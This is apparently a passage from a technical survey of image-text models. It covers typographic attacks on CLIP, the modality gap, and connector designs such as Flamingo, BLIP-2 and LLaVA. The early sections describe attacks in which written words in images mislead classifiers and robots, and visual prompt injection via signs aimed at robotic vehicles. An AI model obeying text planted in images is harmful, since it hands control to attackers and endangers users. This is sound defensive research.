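To measure how often such attacks work, Goh and colleagues printed a short text eight times over each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing about 7% or 8% of the pixels. They counted an attack as successful when the classifier's top choice changed to the attacker's target class.

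| Text on the photograph | Attacker's class | Success |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 36.4% |

Goh and colleagues had trained the classifier in this test on the image encoder's output, using ImageNet's ordinary labels rather than written ones, so the attack had changed what the image encoder produced. The text does not have to match the name of the class, since adding "meow" to other photographs was enough to make the classifier label them as Siamese cats. The success rates are for effective attacks rather than typical ones, because Goh and colleagues had searched for texts that worked.

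*Reading Isn't Believing* (Noever and Noever, 2021) tried many variations within weeks of CLIP's release. CLIP classified an apple with "bee" written on it as a bee, with more than 98% confidence. It also answered "bee" when the written word was "beetle", which was not one of the available classes. A small "bike" written on a photograph of a Model T Ford only lowered CLIP's confidence, while a larger "mountain bike" changed its answer. These were single examples, but later tests on many models confirmed that larger writing has a stronger effect.

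### The same test on 99 models

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 photographs of objects beside sticky notes with unrelated handwritten words, such as a clock with a note reading "taxi". They also made a copy of each photograph with the writing covered in the note's colour. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note. The note is present in both versions of the photograph, so a difference in accuracy must come from the word.

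The writing lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 models that compare images and text by cosine similarity, as CLIP does. (This is an absolute drop, though other papers sometimes quote it as 26%.) The average drop was 36 points when Westerhoff and colleagues added the same words digitally in a uniform font.

OpenAI's CLIP models did much worse than average. The accuracy of the version that takes 336-pixel images fell from 99% to 34%, below the 50% expected from guessing. It chose the word on the note about twice as often as the object. A SigLIP model fell only from 99% to 81%. The number of parameters, or trained values, made no noticeable difference. Models with smaller patches were generally more vulnerable, perhaps because small patches make letters easier to distinguish.

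Training data strongly affected accuracy on the photographs with writing. Westerhoff and colleagues compared models with the same network design and training method but different datasets, and accuracy ranged from 68% to 92%. A model trained on one unfiltered collection of web pairs scored 89%. When the dataset's creators kept only the pairs that OpenAI's CLIP rated as good matches, the resulting model scored 71%. CLIP probably gives high ratings to pictures that contain words from their captions, so the filter probably selected pairs that train a model to read. This is an inference, because Westerhoff and colleagues did not measure how much writing the selected pictures contained, but it fits the account of how captions teach an encoder to read.

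### How the writing reaches the pooled vector

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced how information about written words reaches the class token in CLIP-type vision transformers, whose final state represents the whole image. They trained two linear classifiers on the class token after every layer, one to name the object and one to name the word written over it. Accuracy on the object rose gradually from layer to layer, while accuracy on the word stayed low through the first half of the network, then rose sharply and exceeded 99% at the last layer in every model.

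An attention layer runs several attention operations in parallel, called *heads*, each with its own queries, keys and values. Hufe and colleagues measured how much of the class token's attention each head directed at patches with writing. A few heads in the second half of the network directed an unusually large share there. When the researchers reduced these heads' attention to the patches, the written word influenced the classification less, and when they increased it, the word influenced it more. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the attention directly.

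Their defence, Dyslexify, switches off what these heads add to the class token and leaves the patch vectors alone. It goes through the heads in order of their attention to writing and keeps a head switched off only if that improves accuracy on images with misleading words. It stops before accuracy on ordinary images drops by a full percentage point. In the five models tested, it switched off between 4.5% and 10.1% of all heads, without retraining.

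Dyslexify's largest gain on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, was 22.06 percentage points. It raised one model's accuracy on images with a wrong word printed on them from 46.70% to 68.76%, recovering about 60% of the accuracy lost to the writing. The model's accuracy on ordinary images fell from 83.24% to 82.58%. Dyslexify also worked on handwritten notes, raising another model's accuracy on one collection from 54.4% to 71.0%.

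Altering the encoder in this way makes it much worse at reading text. Hufe and colleagues had the models identify photographed words from a short list of candidates, and one model's accuracy fell from about 66% to 35.5%. Across the models and two list lengths, accuracy fell by 8 to 30 percentage points. An altered encoder would be a poor choice for searching screenshots or reading road signs.

Hufe and colleagues also tested a less elegant defence, which ran a text detector on each image and blurred any writing it found. The model that Dyslexify had raised to 68.76% reached 79.56% with blurring, and accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. Blurring beat Dyslexify at every model size, but it adds a processing step for every image, while Dyslexify alters the model only once. Hufe and colleagues did not test either defence against an attacker who adapts to it. They argue that written words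 do not allow the gradient calculations behind such tests, but an attacker could still try different words and fonts until one worked.

Someone might accept a model that is poor at reading text for medical imaging, where misleading text could cause a wrong diagnosis. Hufe and colleagues added misleading text to photographs of skin lesions and gave them to WhyLesionCLIP, a CLIP-type model for skin diagnosis. On one melanoma dataset, its accuracy fell from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify raised it to 81.4%. The experiment used artificial text and did not involve a clinic, but real medical images do contain writing, such as the "R" that marks the right side on many X-rays.

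### Vision-language models

A vision-language model can process a picture and a question together, instead of only comparing two vectors. Westerhoff and colleagues gave twelve such models their photographs and asked what each photograph showed, with the object and the written word as answer choices. The LLaVA models, an open family, all use the 336-pixel CLIP encoder that scored 34% by itself.

| | Accuracy with the writing covered | Accuracy with the writing visible |
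|---|---|---|
| CLIP encoder used in LLaVA | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Since LLaVA 34B gets its image vectors from the same encoder, those vectors must still contain a good deal of information about the object. A larger language model seems to use that information better. Size isn't the whole explanation, because Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, scored only 71%. The larger models also did better on tests of reading, so a model can resist misleading labels without reading poorly.

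In a preliminary experiment, Westerhoff and colleagues replaced LLaVA's encoder with one that had resisted the notes better, keeping the language model and training data the same. They found no clear gain in robustness, and overall performance fell. Dyslexify may not help LLaVA much either. It stops certain heads from passing writing to the class token, but LLaVA's language model receives the patch vectors, which still carry the writing.

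### Robots and written instructions

A wrong label has physical consequences when a robot acts on it. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) simulated a household robot that fetches a named object. The attacker has no access to the robot's software, but places a sticker in the room with that object's name on it. The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 trials (67.8%). It took the sticker itself in 37 of those trials and a knife in front of the sticker in the other three.

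The robot accepted an object as its target if CLIP scored its similarity to the user's request at 0.28 or higher. Real targets scored between 0.28 and 0.30 and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25, so the threshold worked well without an attack. The stickers scored in the same range as the real targets, so no threshold could have separated them. The robot also stored each label in a map of the room. In several trials it saw the sticker, continued exploring, and later came back for it because of the map.

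These results come from a robot that Iranmanesh and Liu made vulnerable by adding CLIP, to represent other robots that rely on it. The original version used a different object detector, which they say written words do not fool. They also fooled EmbCLIP, an existing navigation system based on CLIP. The 67.8% is a share of the 59 trials, out of 1,199, in which the robot at least carried the right object to its destination when there was no sticker. In 49 of those 59, it then failed to put the object down. The figure therefore measures how often the sticker diverts a robot that would otherwise have carried the right object to the right place, not how often a household robot would fail.

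Writing in an image can also act as an instruction to a vision-language model. The model has learned to follow written requests, and it may follow one in a picture. Attacks that exploit this are known as *visual prompt injection*. For example, a delivery robot might follow a sign that reads "turn around". Iranmanesh and Liu cite CHAI, a study of written signs aimed at drones and ground vehicles that navigate with vision-language models. By optimising both the wording and the appearance of the signs, CHAI succeeded in more than 87% of its experiments with real robotic vehicles. Better reading helps a model distinguish a label from the object it is attached to, but it also helps the model understand a written instruction. To resist the instruction, the model has to recognise that the text doesn't come from its user.

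In tests on four vision-language models in 2026, instructions written in an image worked more often when the image's embedding was closer to the text's, with correlations of -0.71 to -0.93 between distance and success. This doesn't prove that closeness makes an attack work, because small or blurred writing can increase the distance and is also harder for a model to read. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change the distance while keeping the words equally legible.

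## Why image and text embeddings stay apart (from 2022)

CLIP gives even correct matches low similarities, such as the 0.28 to 0.30 in the robot experiments, because of the modality gap between its image and text embeddings. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) named the gap and found it in CLIP and in similar models for video, medical images and amino-acid sequences. Researchers have since disagreed about what causes it and whether closing it helps.

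### Measuring the gap

Let $x_i$ be the embedding of image *i* and $y_i$ the embedding of its caption, all scaled to length 1. The modality gap is the distance between the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding:

$$\text{gap}=\left\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\right\|$$

For CLIP and 5,000 captioned photographs from COCO, Liang and colleagues measured a gap of 0.82.

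When two vectors have length 1, their squared distance is 2(1 - cosine similarity), so a photograph and a caption with a similarity of 0.30 are √1.4, or about 1.18, apart. Vectors at right angles are 1.41 apart, and opposite vectors are 2 apart. The gap between the average image embedding and the average text embedding is smaller than 1.18 because averaging cancels much of what distinguishes one photograph or caption from another.

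Multiplying out the formula shows that the squared gap equals the average similarity between two images, plus the average similarity between two captions, minus twice the average similarity between an image and a caption. For example, if those averages were 0.50, 0.50 and 0.16, the squared gap would be 0.68 and the gap 0.82. So a gap means that embeddings of the same modality are on average more alike than embeddings of different modalities.

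The distance between the two means doesn't measure how close each image is to its own caption. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Two Effects, One Trigger* that images and captions could cover the same region, giving a gap of zero, while every image lay far from its own caption. Their alternative measure compares the average distance within matching pairs with typical distances inside each modality. Other researchers train a linear classifier to tell image embeddings from text embeddings. An accuracy of 50% means the two sets overlap, and 100% means they are completely separate. The classifier can reach 100% even when the means are very close, which complicates the argument about what causes the gap.

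### Narrow cones

Liang and colleagues trace part of the gap to the state of the encoders before training. They took 5,000 embeddings from each of three networks and computed the similarity of every pair within each network. If the embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, the average similarity would be about 0. It was 0.56 in a convolutional image network, 0.47 in CLIP's vision transformer and 0.51 in its text encoder, and no pair had a negative similarity. Each network's embeddings occupied only a narrow cone of directions, a pattern Liang and colleagues call the *cone effect*.

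Untrained networks have even narrower cones. In a ResNet with random weights, the average similarity was 0.99. The effect also appeared when the inputs were random noise, so it doesn't depend on any pattern in the data.

A network's embeddings crowd together largely because of the nonlinear step between layers. ReLU, a common version, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, -1) and (-1, 1), which point in opposite directions, into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. Liang and colleagues proved that a wide layer with random weights followed by ReLU very probably makes two vectors more similar, unless they were already almost parallel, and a deep network repeats this many times.

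The direction of the cone depends on the random starting weights. One network, randomly initialized 25 times, produced 25 distinct cones from the same data. An image encoder and a text encoder therefore start with their embeddings in different cones, and would even if both processed the same modality.

To see how much this matters, Liang and colleagues trained two CLIP models from scratch on COCO. In the first, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. In the second, they rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings before training, which reduced the starting gap to 0.04. Training then widened it to 0.75. The initial separation between the cones therefore contributed to the final gap, but training produced a large gap even when the cones started almost aligned.

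### The loss and its temperature

Liang and colleagues also moved a trained CLIP model's image and text embeddings towards each other in steps and recomputed the contrastive loss each time. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original gap and rose as they closed it. At higher temperatures, closing the gap lowered the loss. When they fine-tuned CLIP at six temperatures, higher temperatures also produced smaller gaps. In a toy version with six image-text pairs on a sphere, separating the images from the text lowered the loss only when two of the images were closer to each other's captions than to their own.

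Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, explain why such errors matter at a low temperature. The loss for image *i* is then roughly

$$\ell_i\approx\frac{\max_j s_{ij}-s_{ii}}{\tau}$$

or the lead of the best-scoring caption over the right one, divided by the temperature. Suppose the right caption scores 0.30 and a wrong one 0.35. At a temperature of 0.01 the loss is about 5. Halving all the differences between similarities would reduce it to about 2.5 without correcting the mistake. An image whose own caption leads by 0.10 loses little from the same change, provided few captions come close, because a rival 0.05 behind still adds less than 0.01 to the loss.

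A gap between image and text embeddings is one way to shrink the differences between image-caption similarities. Suppose every image vector gets an extra component in one direction, every caption vector gets one in the opposite direction, and all the vectors are then scaled back to length 1. The similarities all fall and the differences between them shrink, but their order can stay the same.

Mager and colleagues tested this with two encoders for handwritten digits. Both started with the same weights and received differently distorted copies of each digit, so there was only one modality and the starting cones did not differ. At a temperature of 0.01, the encoders' mean outputs ended up 0.75 apart, and a linear classifier separated the two sets of outputs perfectly. At 0.09, the distance was only 0.07, and at higher temperatures the classifier did no better than guessing.

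In *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024), Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe had earlier removed the distortions as well. They trained two image encoders on identical copies of 2,048 photographs, starting with the encoders' embeddings overlapping. By the end of training the loss was 0.00, yet a linear classifier could separate the two encoders' embeddings with perfect accuracy. They concluded that the loss itself creates the separation, and proposed calling it the *contrastive gap*.

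However, the distance between the means had grown only from 0.00 to 0.06. Their formula squares the distance, so if the reported figure is squared too, it corresponds to about 0.24 on the scale Liang and colleagues used. Either way, it is far below CLIP's 0.82. The experiment shows that a loss near zero doesn't make matching embeddings coincide, as expected when the loss depends on margins, but it doesn't show that the loss alone explains a gap as wide as CLIP's.

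### Captions that leave things out

A photograph contains much more than its caption mentions. Schrodi and colleagues argue that this *information imbalance* is the main cause of the gap. The image alone doesn't determine which details the caption will mention, so the image encoder can't place the image's embedding exactly where the caption's will be. It matches captions best by encoding mainly what they usually name, typically the main object, but the remaining uncertainty limits how similar a matching pair can become.

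Schrodi and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits that varied in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. They used the same images in every training run but changed the captions, which always named the digit and added between one and five of the other properties. The more properties the captions named, the smaller the gap, and with complete captions, training closed a gap that had been wide at the start. They then trained CLIP models on a large collection of web images with full, half and quarter captions, and the full captions again gave the smallest gap.

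Schrodi and colleagues also connected this to the temperature by further training the full-caption model on quarter captions, which made the right answer less certain. The gap grew considerably more when they froze the temperature than when the model could adjust it, but the probabilities became about equally spread out in both cases. They interpret this as evidence that widening the gap lets a model express uncertainty about which caption is right, and that the gap, unlike the temperature, can do so by different amounts for different images.

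### Can the explanations be reconciled?

Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, proved that the gap is zero at the lowest possible loss, given unlimited pairs and encoders that can produce any arrangement, which seems to contradict the account above. The loss is lowest when each image lies exactly on its caption and the pairs are spread evenly over the sphere. In a simplified model where each modality stays inside a cone, the centres of the two cones still converge.

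According to Yi and colleagues, a gap survives only if each modality collapses into a subspace, using only some of the available directions, and the two subspaces differ. In their simplest case, the subspaces are two planes that meet at an angle, and the gap shrinks to the smallest angle the planes allow. They found that CLIP's image and text embeddings do occupy different, partly overlapping subspaces. But their proof assumes the subspaces and doesn't explain why training produces them.

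Most of these findings are compatible. The first proof describes encoders that never rank a wrong caption above the right one, so shrinking the differences between similarities would not help them. Real encoders make some unavoidable mistakes because of mismatched pairs, vague captions and distorted digits, and at a low temperature each of these went with a wider gap. An analysis summarised in *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) also identifies mismatched pairs and the learned temperature as contributors. The starting cones may then influence how far training moves the embeddings before it stops. This account combines separate experiments, several very small, and nobody has tested it as a whole on a model of CLIP's size.

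Schrodi and colleagues report that complete captions let training close the gap, while Fahim and colleagues found perfect separation with identical images. These results can both be correct because they depend on the measure used. A classifier can detect a small, consistent offset even when the distance between means is very small.

### Whether a smaller gap improves accuracy

A model with a wide gap can still rank captions correctly, because ranking depends only on how their scores compare with one another. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO and got a gap of 0.88. The model still ranked the right caption first for 76% of photographs and among the first ten for 99%.

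Schrodi and colleagues compared 98 models and found that those with wider gaps were, if anything, slightly more accurate, probably because model size and training data affect both the gap and accuracy. Among models trained on the same data, a smaller gap went with higher accuracy in seven of ten comparisons, but only two of those seven were statistically significant. One of the three comparisons that showed the opposite was also significant.

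The easiest fix is to shift the finished embeddings. The method of Liang and colleagues moves both captions and photographs, then scales everything back to length 1, which can change how captions rank for a given photograph. Adding the same vector to every caption, with no other change, would raise all their scores for that photograph equally and not change their ranking. The method improved CLIP slightly on five datasets, with the size and direction of the shift chosen for each. Widening the gap worked best on three of them and narrowing it on two. Widening it from 0.82 to 0.97 also made CLIP somewhat less likely to give faces crime-related or non-human labels, for all seven racial groups in the test. White faces had the highest rate of such labels, which fell from 15.7% to 13.7%.

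Yi and colleagues compared three ways of changing CLIP's embeddings after training. They measured the gap as the angle between the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding, and tested zero-shot classification on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes.

| | Gap, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Gap, ImageNet | Accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP unchanged | 74.2° | 65.2% | 71.0° | 63.3% |
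| Shifting | 30.5° | 54.5% | 51.7° | 60.4% |
| Removing dimensions | 73.2° | 6.4% | 69.7° | 49.5% |
| Projecting onto a shared subspace | 30.4° | 64.5% | 50.4° | 62.5% |

The idea of removing dimensions comes from Schrodi and colleagues, who found that two of CLIP's dimensions are enough to tell images from texts perfectly. These dimensions hold large values, so deleting them and rescaling the vectors changes every similarity. In their tests, accuracy dropped sharply, then partly recovered as they removed more dimensions. Yi and colleagues developed the projection, which keeps only directions that both modalities use. It preserved most of the accuracy but didn't improve it.

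One obstacle to aligning the two modalities is that they arrange the same classes differently. For each class, Schrodi and colleagues ranked the other classes by closeness, once with image embeddings and once with text embeddings. On CIFAR-100, about half of all pairs of classes were in opposite orders in the two rankings, as would be expected if the rankings were random. The measure gives distant classes as much weight as close ones, so the rankings may agree better on the closest classes. Shifting one set of embeddings towards the other can't remove these differences.

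### Retraining to close the gap

CLIP's loss compares images only with captions, never with other images. Fahim and colleagues added a term that does:

$$L_{\text{uniform}}=\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{-2\|x_j-x_k\|^2}\right)$$

It falls as the images spread out over the sphere. They added the same term for captions and another that pulls matching pairs together. On their measure, the gap fell from 0.66 to 0.08. Retrieval stayed about the same, and zero-shot accuracy rose on most datasets, such as from 42% to 48% on a collection of everyday objects. But they had replaced CLIP's last layer with a smaller, untrained one and fine-tuned the model only on COCO. This left it with an ImageNet accuracy of about 14%, and gains in such a weak model are poor evidence about CLIP itself.

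Mager and colleagues tried these added terms on CLIP without replacing its last layer. They also tried their own method, which swaps some images and captions within the batch so that the wrong answers for an image include other images. If image and text embeddings drift apart, those images outscore the right caption and the loss rises.

| Fine-tuning on COCO | Gap | Right caption ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
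|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.88 | 75.8% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary loss, temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 49.7% | 15.5% |
| Terms added by Fahim and colleagues | 0.12 | 76.3% | 43.6% |
| Mixing, 1% | 0.12 | 75.8% | 54.0% |
| Mixing, 50% | 0.05 | 75.2% | 46.3% |

Two of these models have the same gap, 0.12, but their ImageNet accuracies are more than ten points apart, so the width of the gap doesn't determine accuracy. Raising the temperature closed the gap almost completely but ruined both retrieval and classification. *ViCLIP-OT* summarises an analysis which found that closing the gap particularly helps retrieval, but in these experiments retrieval hardly improved with any method. Mixing at 1% raised ImageNet accuracy by about two points. All these figures come from fine-tuning an existing CLIP rather than training one from scratch.

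Rotating all the image embeddings together could narrow the gap without changing the similarity of any two images, but retraining does change those similarities. Mager and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect 80 kinds of object from the embeddings of one modality at a time. For images, the average precision was 18% after fine-tuning with the ordinary loss and 70% after fine-tuning with the raised temperature. Objects were therefore easiest to detect from the image embeddings of the raised-temperature model, even though it was the worst at finding captions. The test doesn't establish whether similar photographs would rank near each other in a search, because it measured what a classifier can extract.

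*One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) likewise concludes that the gap has "no single task-independent consequence or remedy".

### Searching images and texts together

The gap between image and text embeddings causes errors when a single search covers both. Suppose the query is a photograph of a beagle, which has a similarity of 0.30 with its caption and about 0.50 with most other photographs. A search limited to captions can still rank the right one first, but in a mixed collection most of the photographs will rank above that caption, whatever they show.

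Role, Meyer and Amblard (2025), in *Fill the Gap*, measured this on two collections, each with 2,500 images and their 2,500 texts. One came from COCO and the other from Conceptual Captions, a set of images and descriptions from the web. They searched with each image and checked whether its own text was among the first 20 results. With CLIP and SigLIP, it almost never was. In CLIP's results for the COCO collection, the first caption, matching or not, appeared at rank 2,474 on average, behind nearly all the photographs.

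They tried two corrections. *Optimal transport* moves one set of points onto another while keeping the total movement small, and they used 5,000 other COCO pairs to learn how to move the image embeddings onto the text embeddings. Their *spectral* method links images to texts, weighting each link by similarity, but doesn't link images to images or texts to texts. It then calculates new coordinates that put strongly linked items close together. The table gives the share of searches that found the right text in the first 20 results, for COCO and then Conceptual Captions. LLM2CLIP is a CLIP-type model with a large language model as its text encoder.

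| | Unchanged | Optimal transport | Spectral, 60 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0% / 0% | 26% / 25% | 68% / 68% |
| SigLIP | 0% / 0% | 18% / 30% | 79% / 74% |
| LLM2CLIP | 8% / 58% | 46% / 48% | 85% / 94% |

The spectral method worked much better and needed no matched pairs for training. Reducing dimensions in the usual way, by keeping the directions in which the embeddings vary most, left CLIP and SigLIP at zero, so the spectral method's improvement must come from the links between modalities. Optimal transport made LLM2CLIP worse on Conceptual Captions, perhaps because it had been trained on COCO.

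The spectral method takes a lot of computation for large collections, and in its basic form it has to recalculate the coordinates when the collection changes. Role and colleagues also didn't compare it with the simpler option of searching the images and texts separately and merging the two lists. That would avoid comparing scores across modalities, although it would still need a rule for how many results to take from each list.

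## Feeding an encoder's output to a language model (2022 to 2023)

CLIP can rank existing captions for a picture, but it can't write one or answer questions about the picture. By 2022, large language models could write and answer questions well, but only from text. Training a new network on images and text together would have been expensive, so several research groups instead trained a connector between an existing image encoder and an existing language model.

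Researchers also wanted to preserve the language model's existing abilities. A network trained on a new task often gets worse at its old ones, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. *Freezing* a network, which means leaving its parameters unchanged during training, avoids this. The connector can still be trained, because the training algorithm works backwards through the frozen language model to calculate how changing each of the connector's parameters would affect the answer. It then adjusts only the connector.

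*Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021) introduced Frozen, an early system of this kind. Its image encoder learned to turn a picture into a few vectors the same width as word embeddings, and the system placed these vectors before the text in the input of an unchanged language model.

### Flamingo

In *Flamingo*, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) joined an image encoder to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. They pretrained the encoder with CLIP's contrastive loss, then froze both networks.

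The encoder outputs a grid of vectors for each picture. A *resampler* reduces these to 64, however many there are. It has 64 trained query vectors, and each uses attention to compute a weighted mixture of the image vectors.

The 64 results don't join the text in Chinchilla's input. Instead, new layers between Chinchilla's own let the text vectors draw on them through *cross-attention*, in which the queries come from the text and the keys and values from the image. In simplified form, a new layer changes a text vector *h* to

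$$h'=h+\tanh(\alpha)\,g(h,v)$$

where *v* stands for the 64 image vectors, *g* for the layer's calculation and α for a trained number that starts at 0. Since tanh(0) is 0, Flamingo initially writes exactly what Chinchilla would. If training raises α to 0.5, the layer contributes 46% of its output. Without this gate, the overall score on five benchmarks fell by 4.2 points and training became unstable.

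DeepMind trained 10.2 billion of the largest Flamingo's 80 billion parameters. The training data came from 43 million web pages, about 2.1 billion images with text, and 27 million short videos. In tests on the smallest version, training the language model as well lowered the overall score by 8.0 points, which Alayrac and colleagues attribute to catastrophic forgetting.

### BLIP-2

*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained far fewer parameters. Its connector, the Q-Former, is a transformer with 188 million parameters and 32 trained queries. For a 224-pixel image, one of its encoders outputs 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers, one for each of 256 patches and one for the class token. The Q-Former reduces these 263,168 numbers to 32 vectors of 768, or 24,576 numbers.

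In the first training stage, the Q-Former learns from images and captions without a language model, while the image encoder stays frozen. The Q-Former trains on three tasks: matching images with captions through a contrastive loss, writing captions using only what its 32 queries have extracted from the image, and classifying whether an image and caption belong together. All three tasks train the queries to extract what captions mention.

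In the second stage, Li and colleagues attached a frozen language model. One more trained layer maps each of the 32 vectors to the width of the language model's word embeddings, and the system places the resulting vectors before the text. These vectors are *soft tokens*, which take the place of word embeddings but need not match any word. Training the largest model through both stages took less than nine days on 16 graphics processors.

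BLIP-2 correctly answered 65.0% of the questions in VQAv2, a standard collection of questions about photographs, without training on them. The largest Flamingo model, which had 54 times as many trained parameters, answered 56.3%. On OK-VQA, where the questions require outside knowledge, Flamingo scored 50.6% and BLIP-2 scored 45.9%. Li and colleagues suggest that Flamingo did better there because its language model, with 70 billion parameters to BLIP-2's 11 billion, contained more knowledge.

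### LLaVA

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, which uses a much simpler connector. LLaVA multiplies each of CLIP's patch vectors by the same trained matrix and places the resulting soft tokens in the input of Vicuna, an open language model.

"Visual Instruction Tuning" trained the model in two stages and kept CLIP's encoder frozen in both. The first stage trained only the matrix connecting the encoder to Vicuna, on 595,000 images with captions. Each example asked for a brief description of the image, and training raised the probability of the real caption. The second stage trained the matrix and Vicuna together on 158,000 examples of conversations, detailed descriptions and reasoning about pictures.

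Liu and colleagues used GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, to write the questions and answers that made up the second-stage examples. They gave it captions and the coordinates of objects, but not the images. The examples could therefore teach LLaVA little about details missing from both the captions and the coordinates.

The table shows which parts each group trained. It includes Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba that *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes.

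| Model and stage | Image encoder | Connector | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo | Frozen | Trained | Frozen, with new trained layers |
| BLIP-2, first stage | Frozen | Trained | Not attached |
| BLIP-2, second stage | Frozen | Trained | Frozen |
| LLaVA, first stage | Frozen | Trained | Frozen |
| LLaVA, second stage | Frozen | Trained | Trained |
| Qwen3-VL, first stage | Frozen | Trained | Frozen |
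| Qwen3-VL, later stages | Trained | Trained | Trained |

Training the language model hurt Flamingo's performance but became normal practice after LLaVA. The training data may explain the difference. DeepMind trained Flamingo on web data that did not include the original training text of Chinchilla, its language model, whereas LLaVA's second training stage is short and uses largely fluent conversation. Alibaba mixes text-only data into Qwen3-VL's later training stages to preserve its language ability.

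### LLaVA-1.5 in numbers

Later in 2023, Liu, Li and colleagues replaced LLaVA's matrix with a small two-layer network and switched to the CLIP encoder that takes 336-pixel images (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). They trained the resulting model, LLaVA-1.5, on 558,000 pairs in the first stage and 665,000 examples in the second, which took about 26 hours on eight graphics processors.

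A 336-pixel image in 14-pixel patches has 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches. Each patch contains 14 × 14 pixels with three colour values, or 588 numbers. CLIP's encoder turns each patch into a vector $z_i$ of 1,024 numbers, which also reflects the rest of the image because of attention. The connector then computes

$$h_i=W_2\,\text{GELU}(W_1z_i+b_1)+b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ expands the vector from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, the width of word embeddings in the 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna. The result passes through GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, and $W_2$ then maps it to another 4,096 numbers.

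| | Vectors | Numbers in each | Total numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches of the image | 576 | 588 | 338,688 |
| After CLIP's encoder | 576 | 1,024 | 589,824 |
| After the connector | 576 | 4,096 | 2,359,296 |

If the user's question has ten tokens, Vicuna receives these 576 vectors and ten word embeddings, 586 in all. Every layer applies the same operations to both kinds.

The connector has about 21 million parameters, or 0.3% of Vicuna's seven billion. The encoder has 24 layers and Vicuna has 32, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). The connector's output vectors are larger than CLIP's but contain no more information about the image, because the connector calculates them from CLIP's output alone. It also processes each vector separately, so Vicuna has to do any comparison of neighbouring patches that remains after CLIP.

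LLaVA uses the patch vectors from CLIP's image encoder, but not CLIP's text encoder or the shared space. CLIP's loss compares captions with the pooled vector, so it trains the patch vectors only indirectly. The connector therefore has to relate CLIP's patch vectors to Vicuna's word embeddings, which were not trained to match them.

Adding a second layer to LLaVA's connector raised accuracy on one set of questions about photographs only from 46.8% to 47.3%. By contrast, Alayrac and colleagues had found that replacing Flamingo's resampler with a simple network of this type lowered the overall score by 4.1 points. The two results are compatible, since Flamingo's language model was frozen and LLaVA's could adjust to a simple connector.

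### Vectors that match no word

A language model uses its embedding table only to look up the first vector for each token. Every later step is arithmetic that works equally well on vectors that aren't in the table. A soft token can therefore take any of a continuous range of values, rather than one of the table's fixed number of rows. Training rewards the connector only for making the right answer more probable, whether or not its output matches a row. A vector that combined "dog", "brown" and "top left" might raise that probability more than any one word's embedding.

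Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, measured how far soft tokens differ from words in GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters. They connected it to the image encoder of another open model, Kimi K2.6, and trained only a connector of 50 million parameters. The average soft token and the average word embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.02 at the input, which rose to 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 by layer 77. These figures compare averages, so individual soft tokens may lie closer to particular words.

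The connector still enabled GLM-5.2 to use the pictures. On MMMU-Pro, a difficult test with pictures from many academic subjects, the model answered 56.8% of the questions correctly with the pictures and 42.3% with only the text.

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts give different final vectors. Their proof doesn't cover soft tokens, so two different images could lead to the same state inside the language model.

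The first training stage needn't match the two sets of vectors precisely. Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, trained connectors on different shares of LLaVA-1.5's 558,000 pairs, then ran the second stage as usual. They got most of the benefit with 10% to 20% of the pairs. Averaging the parameters of two connectors trained on different datasets gave a better overall score than either alone, if both had started from the same random values. With different starting values, averaging ruined the model's captions.

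Gröger and colleagues then skipped the first stage. They calculated a connector that gives image vectors roughly the same average and spread as word embeddings, without using any image-caption pairs. After the second stage, this method beat the standard one in three of seven combinations of encoder and language model, and averaged 98% of the standard method's score in the other four. It was weaker mainly at reading text in images. The first stage thus seems to bring the image vectors into a range that the language model can learn to use, with most of the finer adjustment happening in the second stage. In systems like Lee and colleagues', where the language model stays frozen, the connector has to make all of the adjustments.

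### Sound and video

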